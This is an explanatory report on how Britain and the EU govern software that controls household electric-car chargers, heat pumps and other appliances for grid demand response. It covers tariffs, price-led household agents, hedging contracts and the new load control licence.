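# Governing software agents that run household appliances for the electricity grid

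## How households hand appliance decisions to software

Demand response means changing when people use electricity, or how much they use, in response to a price, a payment or a command. Factories have done it for decades, and households increasingly do it through software. A program in the car charger or on a company's servers sets when the car charges overnight, the heat pump runs and the home battery fills. Governments are now writing rules on who may send commands to an appliance and how far the household can refuse them.

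The timing of electricity use matters because the grid itself stores almost nothing, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. In Britain consumption peaks between about four and seven in the evening, and the power stations and cables needed for those hours are used much less at three in the morning. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and sometimes there is too much of it. The *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026), from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), describes wind farms that are paid to switch off because the grid cannot carry their power to where people would use it. The plan it updates, DESNZ's *Clean flexibility roadmap* (2025), cites modelling from 2021 in which flexibility over minutes to hours cut the cost of the British system by £30 billion to £70 billion between 2020 and 2050. Large batteries and cables to other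 countries provide part of that saving, so households can account for only a share.

The oldest way to shift household electricity demand is through price. A time-of-use tariff sets cheaper hours in advance, usually at night, while a real-time price follows the wholesale market hourly or at shorter intervals. Paying households to use less also works, but it can be expensive. In *Critical Peak Rewards*, Bernard, Metcalfe and Schein studied Britain's Demand Flexibility Service, which paid customers to drop below their predicted use during 16 periods of grid strain in the winter of 2023–24. Customers who opted into an event cut their demand by 23.1%, at an average cost to the system operator of £2,325 per megawatt-hour (about £2.33 per kilowatt-hour). That is nearly nine times the average capped retail price in late 2026.

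### What can wait and what cannot

An appliance can shift its electricity use if it can store energy or if its job has a loose deadline. An electric car stores energy in its battery. A heat pump can warm a building early and then pause for a while, and an air conditioner can cool rooms ahead of time, as long as the occupants stay comfortable. A home battery is the easiest case because shifting electricity is all it does. A washing machine stores nothing, but few people mind whether it finishes at ten in the evening or four in the morning, though the noise may bother neighbours below. Lights, kettles, cookers and televisions can't store energy or wait, so sensible schemes leave them alone.

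Electric cars offer much more energy to shift than laundry does, though far fewer households can shift their charging. In the survey by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, of 4,385 people, *Flexibility and Net Zero Survey Findings Report 2025* (2026), 54% of households said they could move their laundry to off-peak hours, while 6% had an electric car and could move its charging, and 2% had a heat pump and could move its use. DESNZ's roadmap puts the saving from shifting a washing machine and dishwasher at £38 a year, and the saving from charging a car overnight at £330. When Ofgem linked some of the answers to smart-meter readings, it found that a small group of early electric-car owners had most of the untapped potential.

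Heat pumps are harder to shift to off-peak hours. Only 16% of their owners said they ran them exclusively off-peak, and 38% of the rest were willing to change. People are wary of waking up cold, and they notice a mistimed heat pump but not a car that charges late, at 3 a.m.

### One car, fifteen kilowatt-hours

For example, a commuter with an electric car and a 7.4 kW home charger plugs in at 18:00 and needs 15 kWh by 07:00, enough for about fifty miles. (A kilowatt is a rate of energy flow; a kilowatt-hour is the energy delivered at that rate in an hour.) Charging takes just over two hours, but the car will be parked for thirteen. Charging could start at any time until about 04:58 without the driver noticing a difference, so the household has about eleven hours of flexibility to sell.

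The buyers form a chain, and a command to that charger usually starts at the far end, in the wholesale market or the grid operator's control room. In Great Britain the operator is the National Energy System Operator (NESO). It has national forecasts of wind and demand and can see which transmission lines are full, but it has no information about this car. It aims to balance supply and demand at the lowest cost, which it recovers from the companies that use the grid. A separate company runs the distribution network of local wires and transformers, and is concerned with conditions on the street where the car charges.

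The supplier comes next, buying power wholesale and selling it to the household. It has a fast-growing interest in when the household uses power, because Britain is moving to half-hourly settlement, under which a supplier pays for what its customers actually used in each half hour instead of an estimate from an average profile. DESNZ counted more than 11.3 million smart meters on the new system by mid-June 2026, with the rest due by May 2027. Once this household's meter is on the system, moving 15 kWh from six in the evening to three in the morning saves the supplier the difference in wholesale price between those times. An aggregator can take the supplier's place. It pools the flexibility of many homes and sells it, and since 2024 British aggregators have been able to sell it in the wholesale market without supplying anyone with electricity. Suppliers and aggregators can also sell flexibility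 to the grid operator. In the CrowdFlex trial, led by NESO, the charger company Ohme and the supplier OVO Energy passed NESO's requests on to homes over 375 events. By the end, more than 8,000 Ohme customers and 5,900 OVO customers were taking part.

The supplier or aggregator uses a cloud platform, its own or rented, which stores most of the information about the car. A presentation by Octopus Energy, a large British supplier, lists the inputs to its calculation: when the driver plugs in and unplugs, how full the battery is on arrival, the charge the driver wants, where the car is, and market prices. The platform forecasts these, calculates a charging schedule and sends it. The company's stated principle is that the driver's ready time and charge level come before the price of energy.

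The charger carries out the instruction it receives and reports back. Its manufacturer has made most of its money from the sale, but it often still controls the connection through which anyone else can reach the device, which is why suppliers publish lists of compatible brands. The household wants a charged car and a smaller bill, and only it knows whether tomorrow's trip is the usual one. Suppliers reward households in different ways for letting them decide when the car charges. *Beyond Tariffs* (2025), a market study by the consultancy LCP Delta commissioned by five suppliers, found that EDF paid £5 a month for control of the charger, while others gave a lower rate for the electricity. The supplier can work out what shifting a given night's charging was worth, but the household sees only its own share.

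### Three kinds of message

The messages sent down this chain differ in how much they leave for the appliance to decide. The British government sorted them into three categories in August 2026, in DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), while deciding which companies would need a licence to send them.

An instruction is a schedule to follow. In DESNZ's example, an aggregator tells a car charger to stop until midnight and start at 01:00. A constraint is a limit to stay within, such as a ceiling of 5 kW between 17:00 and 19:00. Our charger could still run under that ceiling, but more slowly. The driver who plugs in at 18:00 would have 5 kWh by 19:00 and get the remaining 10 kWh at full power after that. An incentive is information, typically a table of tariff prices, that the appliance uses to make its own schedule.

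Instructions and constraints legally count as load control signals because both shape what the appliance does. Incentives do not, because they leave the decision to the device. This distinction is harder to apply in practice, because many "smart" appliances rely on the manufacturer's servers to make decisions. The server receives a tariff table, which is an incentive, and uses it to send the appliance an instruction. DESNZ acknowledges this problem and plans to exempt manufacturers that optimise purely for the customer's benefit.

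### A timer, an optimiser and a remote controller

A timer charges the car on the same schedule every night. On a tariff with cheap hours from 00:30 to 05:30, the driver sets it for 00:30 and the car has its 15 kWh by about 02:32. The timer needs no data connection and shares no data outside the house. But it can't adjust on a windy night when power is cheaper at 04:00 than at 01:00, and every other timer on that tariff also starts at 00:30.

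A price optimiser reads the half-hourly prices for the coming night and looks for the cheapest way to meet the deadline. If *p* is the price in each half hour and *e* is the energy the car takes in it, the program minimises the sum of *p* × *e*, on condition that the *e*'s add up to 15 kWh by 07:00 and that none exceeds 3.7 kWh, the most a 7.4 kW charger delivers in half an hour. For a single car, the program can rank the 26 half hours between 18:00 and 07:00 by price, charge at full power in the cheapest four, and take the last 0.2 kWh in the fifth. These half hours need not be consecutive, because a car can stop and start charging. A washing machine has to run without interruption, so the optimiser looks for the cheapest unbroken block of time instead. Once the house has a limit on its total power, each appliance's schedule affects the others, and a general optimisation solver becomes useful.

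With a remote controller, the household gives a company the two numbers, 15 kWh and 07:00, and the company decides when to charge the car. In Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus Go*, the driver enters the charge and ready time in an app, and the company schedules charging by wholesale prices. Charging costs from 6.5p per kWh. At that rate, the night's 15 kWh costs about 98p, compared with £3.95 at the average capped rate of 26.32p. The company may reschedule the session at 2 a.m. if wholesale prices change, but the driver pays the same rate for up to six hours of charging a day, three times what this car needs. The household is therefore protected when wholesale prices rise overnight, but doesn't benefit when they fall.

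### From ripple control to language models

Remote control of household appliances is older than the internet. British homes had off-peak heating tariffs from 1978, and in the 1980s a radio signal began switching their hot water on and off. Swiss utilities still switch water heaters and heat pumps by ripple control, a signal sent through the power lines to whole groups of homes at once. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) describes a pilot in which 64 houses replaced their ripple-control receivers with devices that take individual commands. The main changes since the radio switch are that homes can be controlled individually and that data comes back from them.

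LCP Delta sorts current British offers by how much the household does itself. Under manual control, the household watches prices and turns appliances on and off. Under scheduled control, it sets the times and the device follows them, like the timer above. Under autonomous control, it sets limits and a third party decides within them. LCP Delta uses "autonomous" only for control by outside companies, but a household can also run its own optimiser, called a home energy management system. Some of these systems follow fixed rules, while others recalculate the best plan as forecasts change or learn a policy from experience.

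Home energy management systems have sold poorly. The International Energy Agency counted 4 million worldwide in 2020 and estimates that climate targets require 32.7 million by 2030, according to *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025). The paper attributes the poor sales partly to set-up screens. People know that the car has to be ready before work, but they do not want to type that in as a parameter.

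El Makroum and colleagues built a language-model agent that takes a request in ordinary words, fetches the next day's electricity prices, and assigns the washing machine, dishwasher and car to three specialist agents. It can find the car's charging deadline in the owner's calendar without being told. It also sets the schedule itself, whereas earlier systems used the language model only to supply inputs to a conventional optimiser. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, had a single agent do the same job with five different models, and concluded that a separate fixed program should check every schedule before an appliance acts on it. *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026) builds that check into the design. These are all research systems, and timers and suppliers' optimisers provide nearly all the household control in use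 today.

### Joining, refusing and leaving

Four terms describe the household's side of the arrangement, and official documents do not always distinguish them. An override cancels one automated action while the household stays in the scheme. For example, a driver who has to leave at 22:00 can press "bump charge" in the Octopus app to start charging the car at once, at the day rate, and the schedule resumes the next day. An exit ends the household's participation. The difference matters when exiting is inconvenient, because unhappy customers might just keep overriding, as one respondent told DESNZ. They would still count as enrolled but supply no flexibility.

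Households can join a scheme by opting in or through default enrolment, which includes them unless they choose to leave. Nearly all British schemes are opt-in, and the UK government says that consent will remain necessary even as more people take up automated forms. But in July 2026 it also promised to assess whether households that receive public money for low-carbon equipment could be put on a flexible tariff, with the right to opt out. That would be default enrolment in an incentive. Enrolling households by default in a scheme that lets someone else instruct their appliances would be a much bigger step, and the plan does not include it.

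### How much flexibility there is

Britain wants 10 to 12 GW of flexibility from households and businesses by 2030. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so 10 GW equals about 1.35 million chargers like our household's, all running at once. The starting point depends on who is counting. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems Programme (SSES)* (2025) gives 2.5 GW for 2023, whereas the roadmap published four months earlier shows 1.6 GW for 2024, and it is unlikely that capacity shrank. The target is somewhere between four and seven and a half times the base. The roadmap breaks its figures down by source, using a scenario from NESO:

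| Source of flexibility (GW) | 2024 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and commerce | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Household appliances | 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Smart car charging | 0.2 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| Cars feeding power back | 0.0 | 1.2 | 40.6 |
| Heat storage, district heating and hybrid heat pumps | 0.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 |

Businesses supplied half of the 2024 total. Most of the growth to 2030 has to come from homes. NESO expects to get most of the flexibility indirectly, through the wholesale market, and to buy a smaller part as a service.

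Take-up so far is uneven. Of the 19 million households in LCP Delta's data, 2.6 million had a time-of-use tariff in 2025, but 2 million of those were on the old day-and-night kind. Half a million were on offers for electric cars, and over 300,000 let their supplier manage the charging. Ofgem's *Flexibility and Net Zero Survey Headline Findings 2025* (2026) describes smart charging as now normal among electric-car drivers, but reports that many consumers are uncomfortable with an outside company managing their charging or heating. The International Energy Agency wants 500 GW of demand response worldwide by 2030, ten times the 2020 level, with about 60% of it from buildings and household cars.

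### Four positions

There are four main views on how to govern software that runs household appliances. The first is that households should receive accurate prices and leave the response to software that works for them. The second is that companies should be allowed to control appliances in large numbers, under a licence that makes them responsible for security and fair treatment. The third is that operators of local networks should have the power to limit household load when a cable or transformer nears its capacity. The fourth is that consent should take priority over all of these, so that nobody controls an appliance unless the household has knowingly agreed and can easily override the control or withdraw.

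These approaches can be combined, and most countries will end up with a mixture, but they rest on different guesses about the facts, including how many households will take part. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, offered managed charging to every electric-car owner in one Californian utility's area and got low enrolment even with high incentives, which casts doubt on any plan that relies on volunteers. An agent run by a supplier may also put the supplier's margin ahead of the driver's bill.

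Cheap hours can overload the local grid when everyone shifts their electricity use into them. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) summarises an experiment with 202 car owners in Alberta, in which a reward for off-peak charging more than doubled the overloads on simulated local transformers, while managed charging halved them. That result favours central control, but central control also allows a faulty or hostile command to affect many homes at once. If the 300,000 British homes whose suppliers manage their charging all had a 7.4 kW charger and a car plugged in, a command that reached every one of them could switch 2.2 GW simultaneously.

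## The case for prices and the household's own agent

One way to avoid that risk is to send prices instead of commands, so that nobody outside the home needs to be able to switch appliances on or off. In this price-led approach, the supplier publishes the price of electricity for each half hour. A household energy agent, software that works within limits the household has set, then decides when the car charges or the heat pump runs.

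### What only the household knows

If electricity costs 100p per kilowatt-hour at six in the evening and 10p at three in the morning, moving a kilowatt-hour of use saves 90p. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much the delay inconveniences the household. A nurse who drives to a night shift at nine would pay far more than 90p to have an electric car charged in time, while a neighbour who leaves at seven the next morning loses nothing by waiting. If every agent moves consumption only when the saving outweighs the inconvenience, evening demand falls in the homes that mind least, without anyone having to find out which homes those are.

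A company that controlled both cars would have to ask the drivers how urgently they needed to charge. If urgent cars go first at no extra cost, every driver has a reason to claim urgency. Drivers who have to pay to charge sooner gain nothing by exaggerating.

The household doesn't need to know much about the grid either. Whether the wind drops or a power station fails, the price rises, and the agent needs only the price. Friedrich Hayek made this argument about whole economies in 1945. On the blog Knowledge Problem (2008), which takes its name from his argument, the economist Lynne Kiesling applied it to a refrigerator. A fridge stays cold for a while with its compressor off, so an owner who pays real-time prices could program it to pause on a hot August afternoon, with the meter passing the price to the fridge. Kiesling also described a home computer that looks up the price and adjusts the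 thermostat by the owner's rules.

Two American utilities, Southern California Edison and Rocky Mountain Power, instead paid customers for permission to turn down their air conditioners when demand neared capacity. Knowledge Problem's *Pricing and Technology Combine To Help Consumers Manage Energy Costs* treats this as a legitimate product, but one that requires customers to give up some control.

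The price-led approach also keeps more data in the house. An agent in the home can keep data on the driver's movements and the car's battery level without sharing it. The supplier receives only the half-hourly meter readings it needs for the bill, though these can also reveal a fair amount about the household.

### Spot pricing and the software to follow it

Economists considered time-of-day electricity prices long before households had software to follow them. In 1951 Hendrik Houthakker examined two-rate tariffs and saw little point in a third rate, because each extra rate would bring a smaller benefit while consumers' costs kept rising. Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Flexible Demand*, quote this judgement and reply that markets now publish hourly prices and meters can bill by them.

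In *Homeostatic control*, Schweppe, Tabors and Kirtley (1981) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a marketplace between the utility and its customers. The name comes from the way a body keeps its temperature steady. When demand approaches the utility's capacity, the utility raises the price, the customers who can most easily cut back do so, and supply and demand return to balance. Early writers on the idea expected it to suit large industrial customers best. They also saw that some customers would not want to risk a changing price, and suggested selling them options or futures, which settle the terms of a purchase in advance.

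Later economists estimated the savings. Brandkamp (2025), in *Hedging households against extreme electricity prices*, cites work by Borenstein and Holland, who found that wide adoption in California would cut consumers' total electricity bill by 3–11% in the long run. Holland and Mansur estimated short-run savings of only 0.24–2.5%. Savings are larger in the long run because a flatter peak eventually lets the system do without some of its power stations.

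In *The Energy Box*, Livengood and Larson (2009) described a design for the household's side of the market, a local controller that would manage a home's electricity use automatically. They thought demand-sensitive pricing would almost certainly be the standard tariff within ten years. That did not happen, and most British households still have no time-of-use tariff.

### Rights to prices and data

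An agent can do little on a tariff that never changes. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019) entitles customers with a smart meter to a dynamic-price contract, whose price follows the spot market, where electricity is traded for the same day or the next. Under Article 11, at least one supplier in each country and every supplier with more than 200,000 customers must offer such a contract. Suppliers must explain the risks and get a customer's consent before making the switch.

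Few households have used this right. According to the European Commission's *On market-based electricity supply prices, effective retail market competition* (2026), dynamic contracts are available to households in 16 of the 27 member states, and take-up exceeds 5% in only five: Finland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Part of the reason is that only about 60% of EU electricity customers had a smart meter at the end of 2024. The EU's energy regulators put the potential reward at the price of a coffee a day, which comes to several hundred euros a year (ACER-CEER, 2025).

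The EU has since added the opposite right, to a fixed-term, fixed-price contract, which EUR-Lex's *Internal market for electricity* lists beside the right to a dynamic one. Households may also hold several supply contracts at once. In the European Commission's example, the car has a dynamic contract, the heat pump a time-of-use contract, and everything else a fixed price. The household then bears price risk only for appliances whose use can be delayed.

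The agent also needs to know how full the car's battery is, and the manufacturer often holds that reading on its own servers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of a connected product the right to have its data sent to a third party they choose, free of charge and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously and in real time. This right does not extend to controlling the product, so an agent that can read the battery level may still need the manufacturer's cooperation to start the charger.

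Britain, which is outside the EU, has started with the prices themselves. The UK government's *Notice of Modification of the Electricity Supply Standard Licence Conditions* (2026) requires suppliers to provide their tariffs in a standard machine-readable format from 18 February 2027, a few months later than DESNZ had planned. An agent will look up the supplier's address in a public register, request the supplier's list of tariffs, and fetch the prices for its household's tariff. Any individual or organisation may do this, so a hobbyist's program has the same access as a large company's.

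Suppliers must make a changed price available at least 60 minutes before it takes effect. That is too little notice for the agent charging the commuter's car, which is plugged in at 18:00, because the agent has to compare prices for the hours through to 07:00. Unless suppliers publish prices further ahead than the rule requires, the agent will have to forecast them. The company that runs the register will check that suppliers' systems respond properly, but not that the prices are right. Suppliers must, however, take all reasonable steps to keep prices accurate under the licence.

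Energy UK (2026), the suppliers' trade body, objected that outside users of the data will not necessarily follow the guidance that suppliers do, such as Ofgem's on the ethical use of AI. Suppliers have an obvious interest in new rivals carrying the same burdens, but this gap in guidance does exist, especially for companies covered by DESNZ's planned licence exemption.

Britain has not yet decided how such an agent would get access to the appliance. DESNZ has promised later rules requiring appliances to meet a common standard for exchanging data and commands. The requirement is meant to let households switch between flexibility companies, and it is not yet clear whether software that a household runs for itself will get the same access.

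### Texas, February 2021

The most damaging example for this position is the winter storm of February 2021 in Texas, which left the state severely short of electricity. A scarcity price of $9 per kilowatt-hour applied for more than 64 hours over several days. Brandkamp recounts that the small minority of households on dynamic prices received bills of more than $100 a day. A home that used 20 kWh in a day at that price would have owed $180.

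An agent could have done little about it. Moving a car's charging from evening to night saves nothing if power costs $9 at night as well, and a home with electric heating needs more power in a storm. Texas banned wholesale-price plans for households later that year.

A price cap would have protected these customers, but caps are usually too low to give people much reason to cut back during a shortage, when cutting back is most valuable. Economists including Severin Borenstein and Frank Wolak have instead proposed a contract that protects the household's bill but still charges the high price for each additional kilowatt-hour.

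### Fixing the price of an expected quantity

The household buys the amount it expects to use in advance, at a fixed price. Afterwards it settles only the difference between that amount and what it actually used, at the spot price. If *Q* is the quantity bought ahead, *F* its fixed price, *q* the actual use and *S* the spot price, then:

bill = *F* × *Q* + *S* × (*q* − *Q*)

Suppose a household has bought 2 kWh at 25p per kWh for one evening hour, and the spot price in that hour turns out to be 100p. If it uses exactly 2 kWh, it pays 50p whatever the spot price. If its agent instead moves 1.5 kWh of that use to a later hour when electricity costs 10p, the household earns 150p at the spot price for the energy it bought but didn't use, and pays 15p for the same amount later. After the original 50p, it ends up 85p in credit.

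| What the household does | Flat 25p tariff | Spot price only | 2 kWh bought ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 2 kWh in the expensive hour | 50p | 200p | 50p |
| Moves 1.5 kWh to the 10p hour | 50p | 65p | 85p credit |
| Uses 3 kWh in the expensive hour | 75p | 300p | 150p |

Moving the 1.5 kWh saves 135p both on the spot price and under the advance purchase, but nothing on the flat tariff. The bill also equals *S* × *q* + (*F* − *S*) × *Q*, and the household cannot change the second term on the day. The agent can therefore ignore the advance purchase and plan from spot prices, using the same program as on an ordinary dynamic tariff.

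The supplier can pay the 150p without losing money if it has also bought the 2 kWh ahead, because it can sell the unused 1.5 kWh in the market for that amount. A supplier that had promised the fixed price without buying ahead would be in serious financial trouble in a Texan winter, so the household's protection depends on what the supplier has bought.

The contract also removes the need to estimate what each home would otherwise have used, which was a problem with schemes like Britain's Demand Flexibility Service. The contract specifies the quantity, and the household has paid for it.

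Versions of this contract already exist. American utilities have sold them to commercial customers since the 1990s, usually for 100% of typical consumption. Hirth, Schlecht and Mühlenpfordt (2023) worked on a household version for the German supplier LichtBlick in *Stromtarife für Preissicherheit und Flexibilität*. The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse recommends replacing fixed-price contracts with "profile contracts" in *Closing supply gaps in the electricity market*. In a related arrangement, the Australian retailer Amber caps the average price a customer pays over each quarter (*Demand-side hedging and market participation*). It recovers the cost through the fixed charge, so the customer still gains by avoiding expensive hours after reaching the cap.

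### The household that cannot shift

A household that can't move any consumption pays 50p in the example, the same as on the flat tariff, provided it uses the amount it bought. The third row of the table shows what happens if a cold evening pushes its use to 3 kWh. The extra kilowatt-hour costs 100p, which brings the bill to 150p. That is half what it would pay on the spot price alone, but twice the flat-tariff bill. Cold weather tends to raise demand and prices together, so the extra use is likely to come when prices are high.

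The household could buy more than it expects to need. Brandkamp modelled the best amount to buy for 2,159 British households that had half-hourly prices and no such protection. The best amount averaged 59% of a household's typical use, rising to 77% for homes with electric heating and falling to 22% for homes with solar panels. Like other insurance, the contract was worth little in ordinary times, equivalent to a 0.3% cut in the average price, but in a simulated Texas-style shortage it was worth the equivalent of a 19% cut. These results come from a model with assumed attitudes to risk.

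Insurance costs money even when prices don't spike. If the spot price falls to 10p, our household has still paid 50p for electricity worth 20p. The advance price is also unlikely to be 25p at every hour. Suppliers would charge more for early evening than for the middle of the night, so a family that cooks, washes and heats the house at six would pay more than it does on a flat tariff, where households with lighter evening use subsidise it. Supporters of accurate prices regard the end of that subsidy as a benefit, but the family probably won't.

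### What a national price leaves out

The argument so far depends on the price reflecting scarcity when the household uses the electricity. But most "real-time" household prices come from the day-ahead market, in which suppliers bid based on a forecast of demand. Kühnlenz and colleagues simulated flexible users who shift their consumption in response to these prices. The shift makes the forecast wrong, and suppliers must correct the error in the balancing market, where electricity generally costs more. The system copes with a small number of flexible users, but total costs rise as their number grows.

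The suppliers in this simulation forecast from past averages, so they never anticipate how customers will react to tomorrow's prices. Real suppliers could learn to, so the result is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it would be. Kühnlenz and colleagues propose that suppliers offer the market several alternative patterns of demand and let it select one. The supplier then has to get its customers to follow the chosen pattern, either through its own prices or through the direct control that the price-led approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

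The local network is a harder problem because Great Britain has one wholesale price for the whole country. Twenty 7.4 kW chargers on the same street draw 148 kW if they all run in the same cheap half hour, and the price is the same whether the street's cable can carry 100 kW or 200 kW.

In theory the answer is a more local price. Biggar (2022) argues that if customers didn't mind risk, the correct contract would charge each of them the price at their own point in the distribution network. But Biggar assumes that somebody can calculate those prices, and notes that research on them is still under way. Network charges are a cruder substitute. They make up about 24% of the average EU household's electricity bill, and the European Commission wants them to reflect the cost of peak use. A charge that is higher every evening can discourage evening charging in general, but it doesn't show when a particular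 transformer is about to overload.

Homes without flexible appliances have little to gain directly. *Can Households Help Balance the Grid?*, a study of Norwegian households, found that those on dynamic contracts cut their peak-hour consumption by an average of 3.3%. Homes with electric cars cut more, particularly if they had smart charging. Most British households have no electric car. They may benefit if flexible neighbours lower the cost of the whole system, but their own agents would have little to do beyond starting the washing machine and dishwasher at night.

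## The case for licensing companies that control appliances

The price-led approach depends on households having their own energy agent, and few have one. More than 300,000 British homes instead let their electricity supplier decide when the car charges. Supporters of licensing accept this arrangement as long as a regulator can hold the company to account. A licensed company may control appliances in thousands of homes, but the regulator vets it first, can demand information from it and can stop it from operating.

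### What a company can offer

Reliability is the main thing a company can sell that a single household can't. The grid operator, NESO, needs to know how far demand will fall when it asks, and one car is little use because it may be out. Suppose each car in a pool has an even chance of being plugged in at a given moment, independently of the others. With one 7.4 kW charger, the company can offer either 7.4 kW or nothing. With 10,000, it can expect about 5,000 cars to be plugged in, which is 37 MW. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50 cars. That is only 1% of the expected number, so the company can promise 36 MW and almost always deliver it. Real drivers are less independent, since a bank holiday changes many people's plans at once, but a company with a few years of data can forecast much of that.

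A company can also take on the price risk that hurt Texan households in 2021, as Octopus Energy does when it bills drivers at a fixed rate. A company can stagger when its customers' cars charge, whereas separate agents that use the same prices tend to pick the same half hours.

The argument for a licence is that customers can't see some kinds of harm and don't bear others. A driver can tell whether an electric car was charged by seven, but not whether the company's servers are secure or whether its commands to thousands of other chargers are straining the grid. Neighbours who lose power in a blackout have no contract with the company, and a lawsuit is worth little if the company has gone bust. Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), the regulator's decision on how it will run Britain's new load control licence, names three risks that the licence should address: poor treatment of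 customers by new kinds of business, weak cyber security, and instability when large amounts of demand respond to signals.

Some companies told the government that existing law already required them to treat customers fairly. DESNZ replied that people need more assurance than that before they hand over control of their appliances, and that Ofgem needs powers to penalise companies that fall short.

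The British licence is the most fully worked-out design of this kind. The account below follows the main decisions that DESNZ and Ofgem published on 7 August 2026. The final wording may differ in places, because DESNZ still planned to publish the final licence conditions before putting the regulations to Parliament that autumn, and both Houses have to approve them.

### Two roles

The licence covers two jobs. A load controller creates the signals that control an appliance, or changes their effect. A flexibility service provider holds the contract with the household. A large supplier often does both, but if it signs up electric vehicle drivers and pays a software company to schedule their charging, each company needs a licence for its own part of the work.

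Load controllers and flexibility service providers must both show that they have the staff, systems and contracts to do the job, can pay their debts, and have senior managers who are fit to run the business. They must give Ofgem information when it asks and report serious problems unprompted. Load controllers also have duties on the grid's technical codes, cyber security and checking their own signals. Flexibility service providers also have duties on fair treatment, suitable recommendations and letting customers leave.

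DESNZ makes the company that has the contract with the household answerable to it. If the car's battery is empty in the morning, the driver complains to that company, the flexibility service provider, without having to work out whose server sent the command. The provider must belong to the Energy Ombudsman scheme for settling disputes. A shop or car brand may sell the service under its own name, provided the terms make clear which licensed company the customer is dealing with. Twenty-two of the 31 organisations that answered the question supported this part of the design, compared with 14 of 31 for the proposed definition of a load controller.

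Working without a licence or an exemption will be a criminal offence. Ofgem can also revoke a licence, usually with 30 days' notice, but with only seven days' notice if the company misstated a material fact in its application, and 24 hours' notice if it is insolvent. A company that defies an enforcement order first gets three months to comply, so removing it would take at least four months. That is slow if the company is sending dangerous commands, and Ofgem would have to rely on its orders to keep the grid safe in the meantime.

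### Who creates the signal

A company legally counts as a load controller if it creates a load control signal, or changes one "for the purposes of changing the effect" on the appliance. The purpose requirement excludes telecoms companies, which add routing information to messages, and manufacturers that translate a command into a format their charger can use.

An earlier draft, *The Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026* (2026), on which DESNZ consulted from December 2025, also covered anyone who controlled the timing of a signal in order to adjust an appliance's electricity use. Companies asked whether that included someone who only told a load controller what pattern of demand they wanted. DESNZ dropped the phrase, reasoning that the signal itself contains the start and stop times, so whoever writes the signal decides the timing. It also saw no sense in licensing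 a decision not to send a signal. But failing to pass on a signal can still matter. If a relay company held back a command to stop charging at six in the evening, thousands of cars would keep charging.

DESNZ published a table of cases to show how it intends the test to work. In condensed form:

| What happens | Load controller? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An aggregator tells a charger to stop until midnight and start at 01:00 | Yes | The message fixes when the charger runs |
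| An aggregator limits an appliance to 5 kW between 17:00 and 19:00 | Yes | The limit shapes what the appliance can do |
| An intermediary alters the power or times in such a message | Yes | The appliance will behave differently |
| A data platform sends out prices, weather or carbon figures | No | The appliance decides how to respond |
| A supplier publishes a tariff and the appliance makes its own schedule | No | The supplier neither instructs nor limits the appliance |
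| A manufacturer's server reads the tariff and instructs the appliance | Yes, but exempt | The manufacturer acts only for the customer |
| A communications company queues or reroutes messages | No | The effect on the appliance stays the same |
| A manufacturer sends a software update that leaves load control alone | No | The update neither creates nor alters a signal |

Under the price-led approach, companies offer incentives but the appliance makes the decision, so the companies do not need a license. This exemption is necessary because every company that published a tariff would otherwise have to apply for one.

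The line between an incentive and an instruction is less clear when the sender can predict the response. If the supplier sets a price of 5p between 01:00 and 03:30 and 30p at all other times, it determines when a price-optimising charger will run almost as surely as if it had sent a schedule. DESNZ seems aware of this, since in its table it clears a data platform that sends incentives "without knowledge of how the ESA [energy smart appliance] is likely to respond". But it attaches no such condition to a supplier's tariff, although the supplier has more reason than anyone to learn how its customers' chargers behave.

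The law firm CMS interpreted the earlier draft more strictly. Its *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme* treats a supplier as a load controller if the supplier's price signal prompts a home energy manager to pause car charging at peak times. Under the August table, the same supplier would probably not need a licence, provided the home energy manager makes its own decision.

### The manufacturers' objection

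Much of the opposition to the draft definition was about appliances that already adjust themselves, such as a heat pump that runs earlier because cold weather is coming. The draft would have required the manufacturer to hold a licence if its server made that decision, but not if a chip in the heat pump did.

Respondents pointed out that manufacturers would then face two sets of rules, one for the product and another for the service. Some warned that manufacturers might remove smart features to avoid needing a licence, leaving customers with worse appliances and the grid with less flexibility.

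DESNZ responded by proposing an exemption for companies that control appliances only to benefit the consumer, and not to provide services to anyone who operates an electricity network or trades in the wholesale market. Proving a company's purpose is difficult, so DESNZ intends to look at its business relationships instead. A company loses the exemption if it trades in the wholesale market itself or sells flexibility to NESO or a local network operator, even if nobody can show that its customers' appliances are involved. It also loses the exemption if it, or its partner in serving the household, has a contract with such a trader about how control of the household's appliances is used.

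Contrary to what DESNZ says, this only partly returns the licence to the scope the department proposed in 2024. DESNZ says the 2024 proposal could cover shifting an appliance's use in response to a time-of-use tariff, because the shift can benefit suppliers. A manufacturer's server that shifts use in this way is now exempt. The supplier still benefits when a car charges at three in the morning, but it has no contract with the manufacturer.

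The licence applies to home car chargers, private electric cars, home batteries, most electric heating and hot-water equipment, and devices used to control any of these. A company that controls only washing machines or fridges is exempt, as is one that controls only public chargers or rapid chargers of 50 kW or more. Flexibility service providers that deal only with larger businesses are also exempt, on the grounds that these customers can protect their own interests.

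### Small companies

A licence costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs an established supplier, which already has compliance staff and security procedures. DESNZ estimates that in some cases the cost would exceed 10% of a small company's revenue, though it admits that few companies gave it usable figures. In August 2026 it asked for views on whether to exempt only small load controllers, small flexibility service providers as well, or neither.

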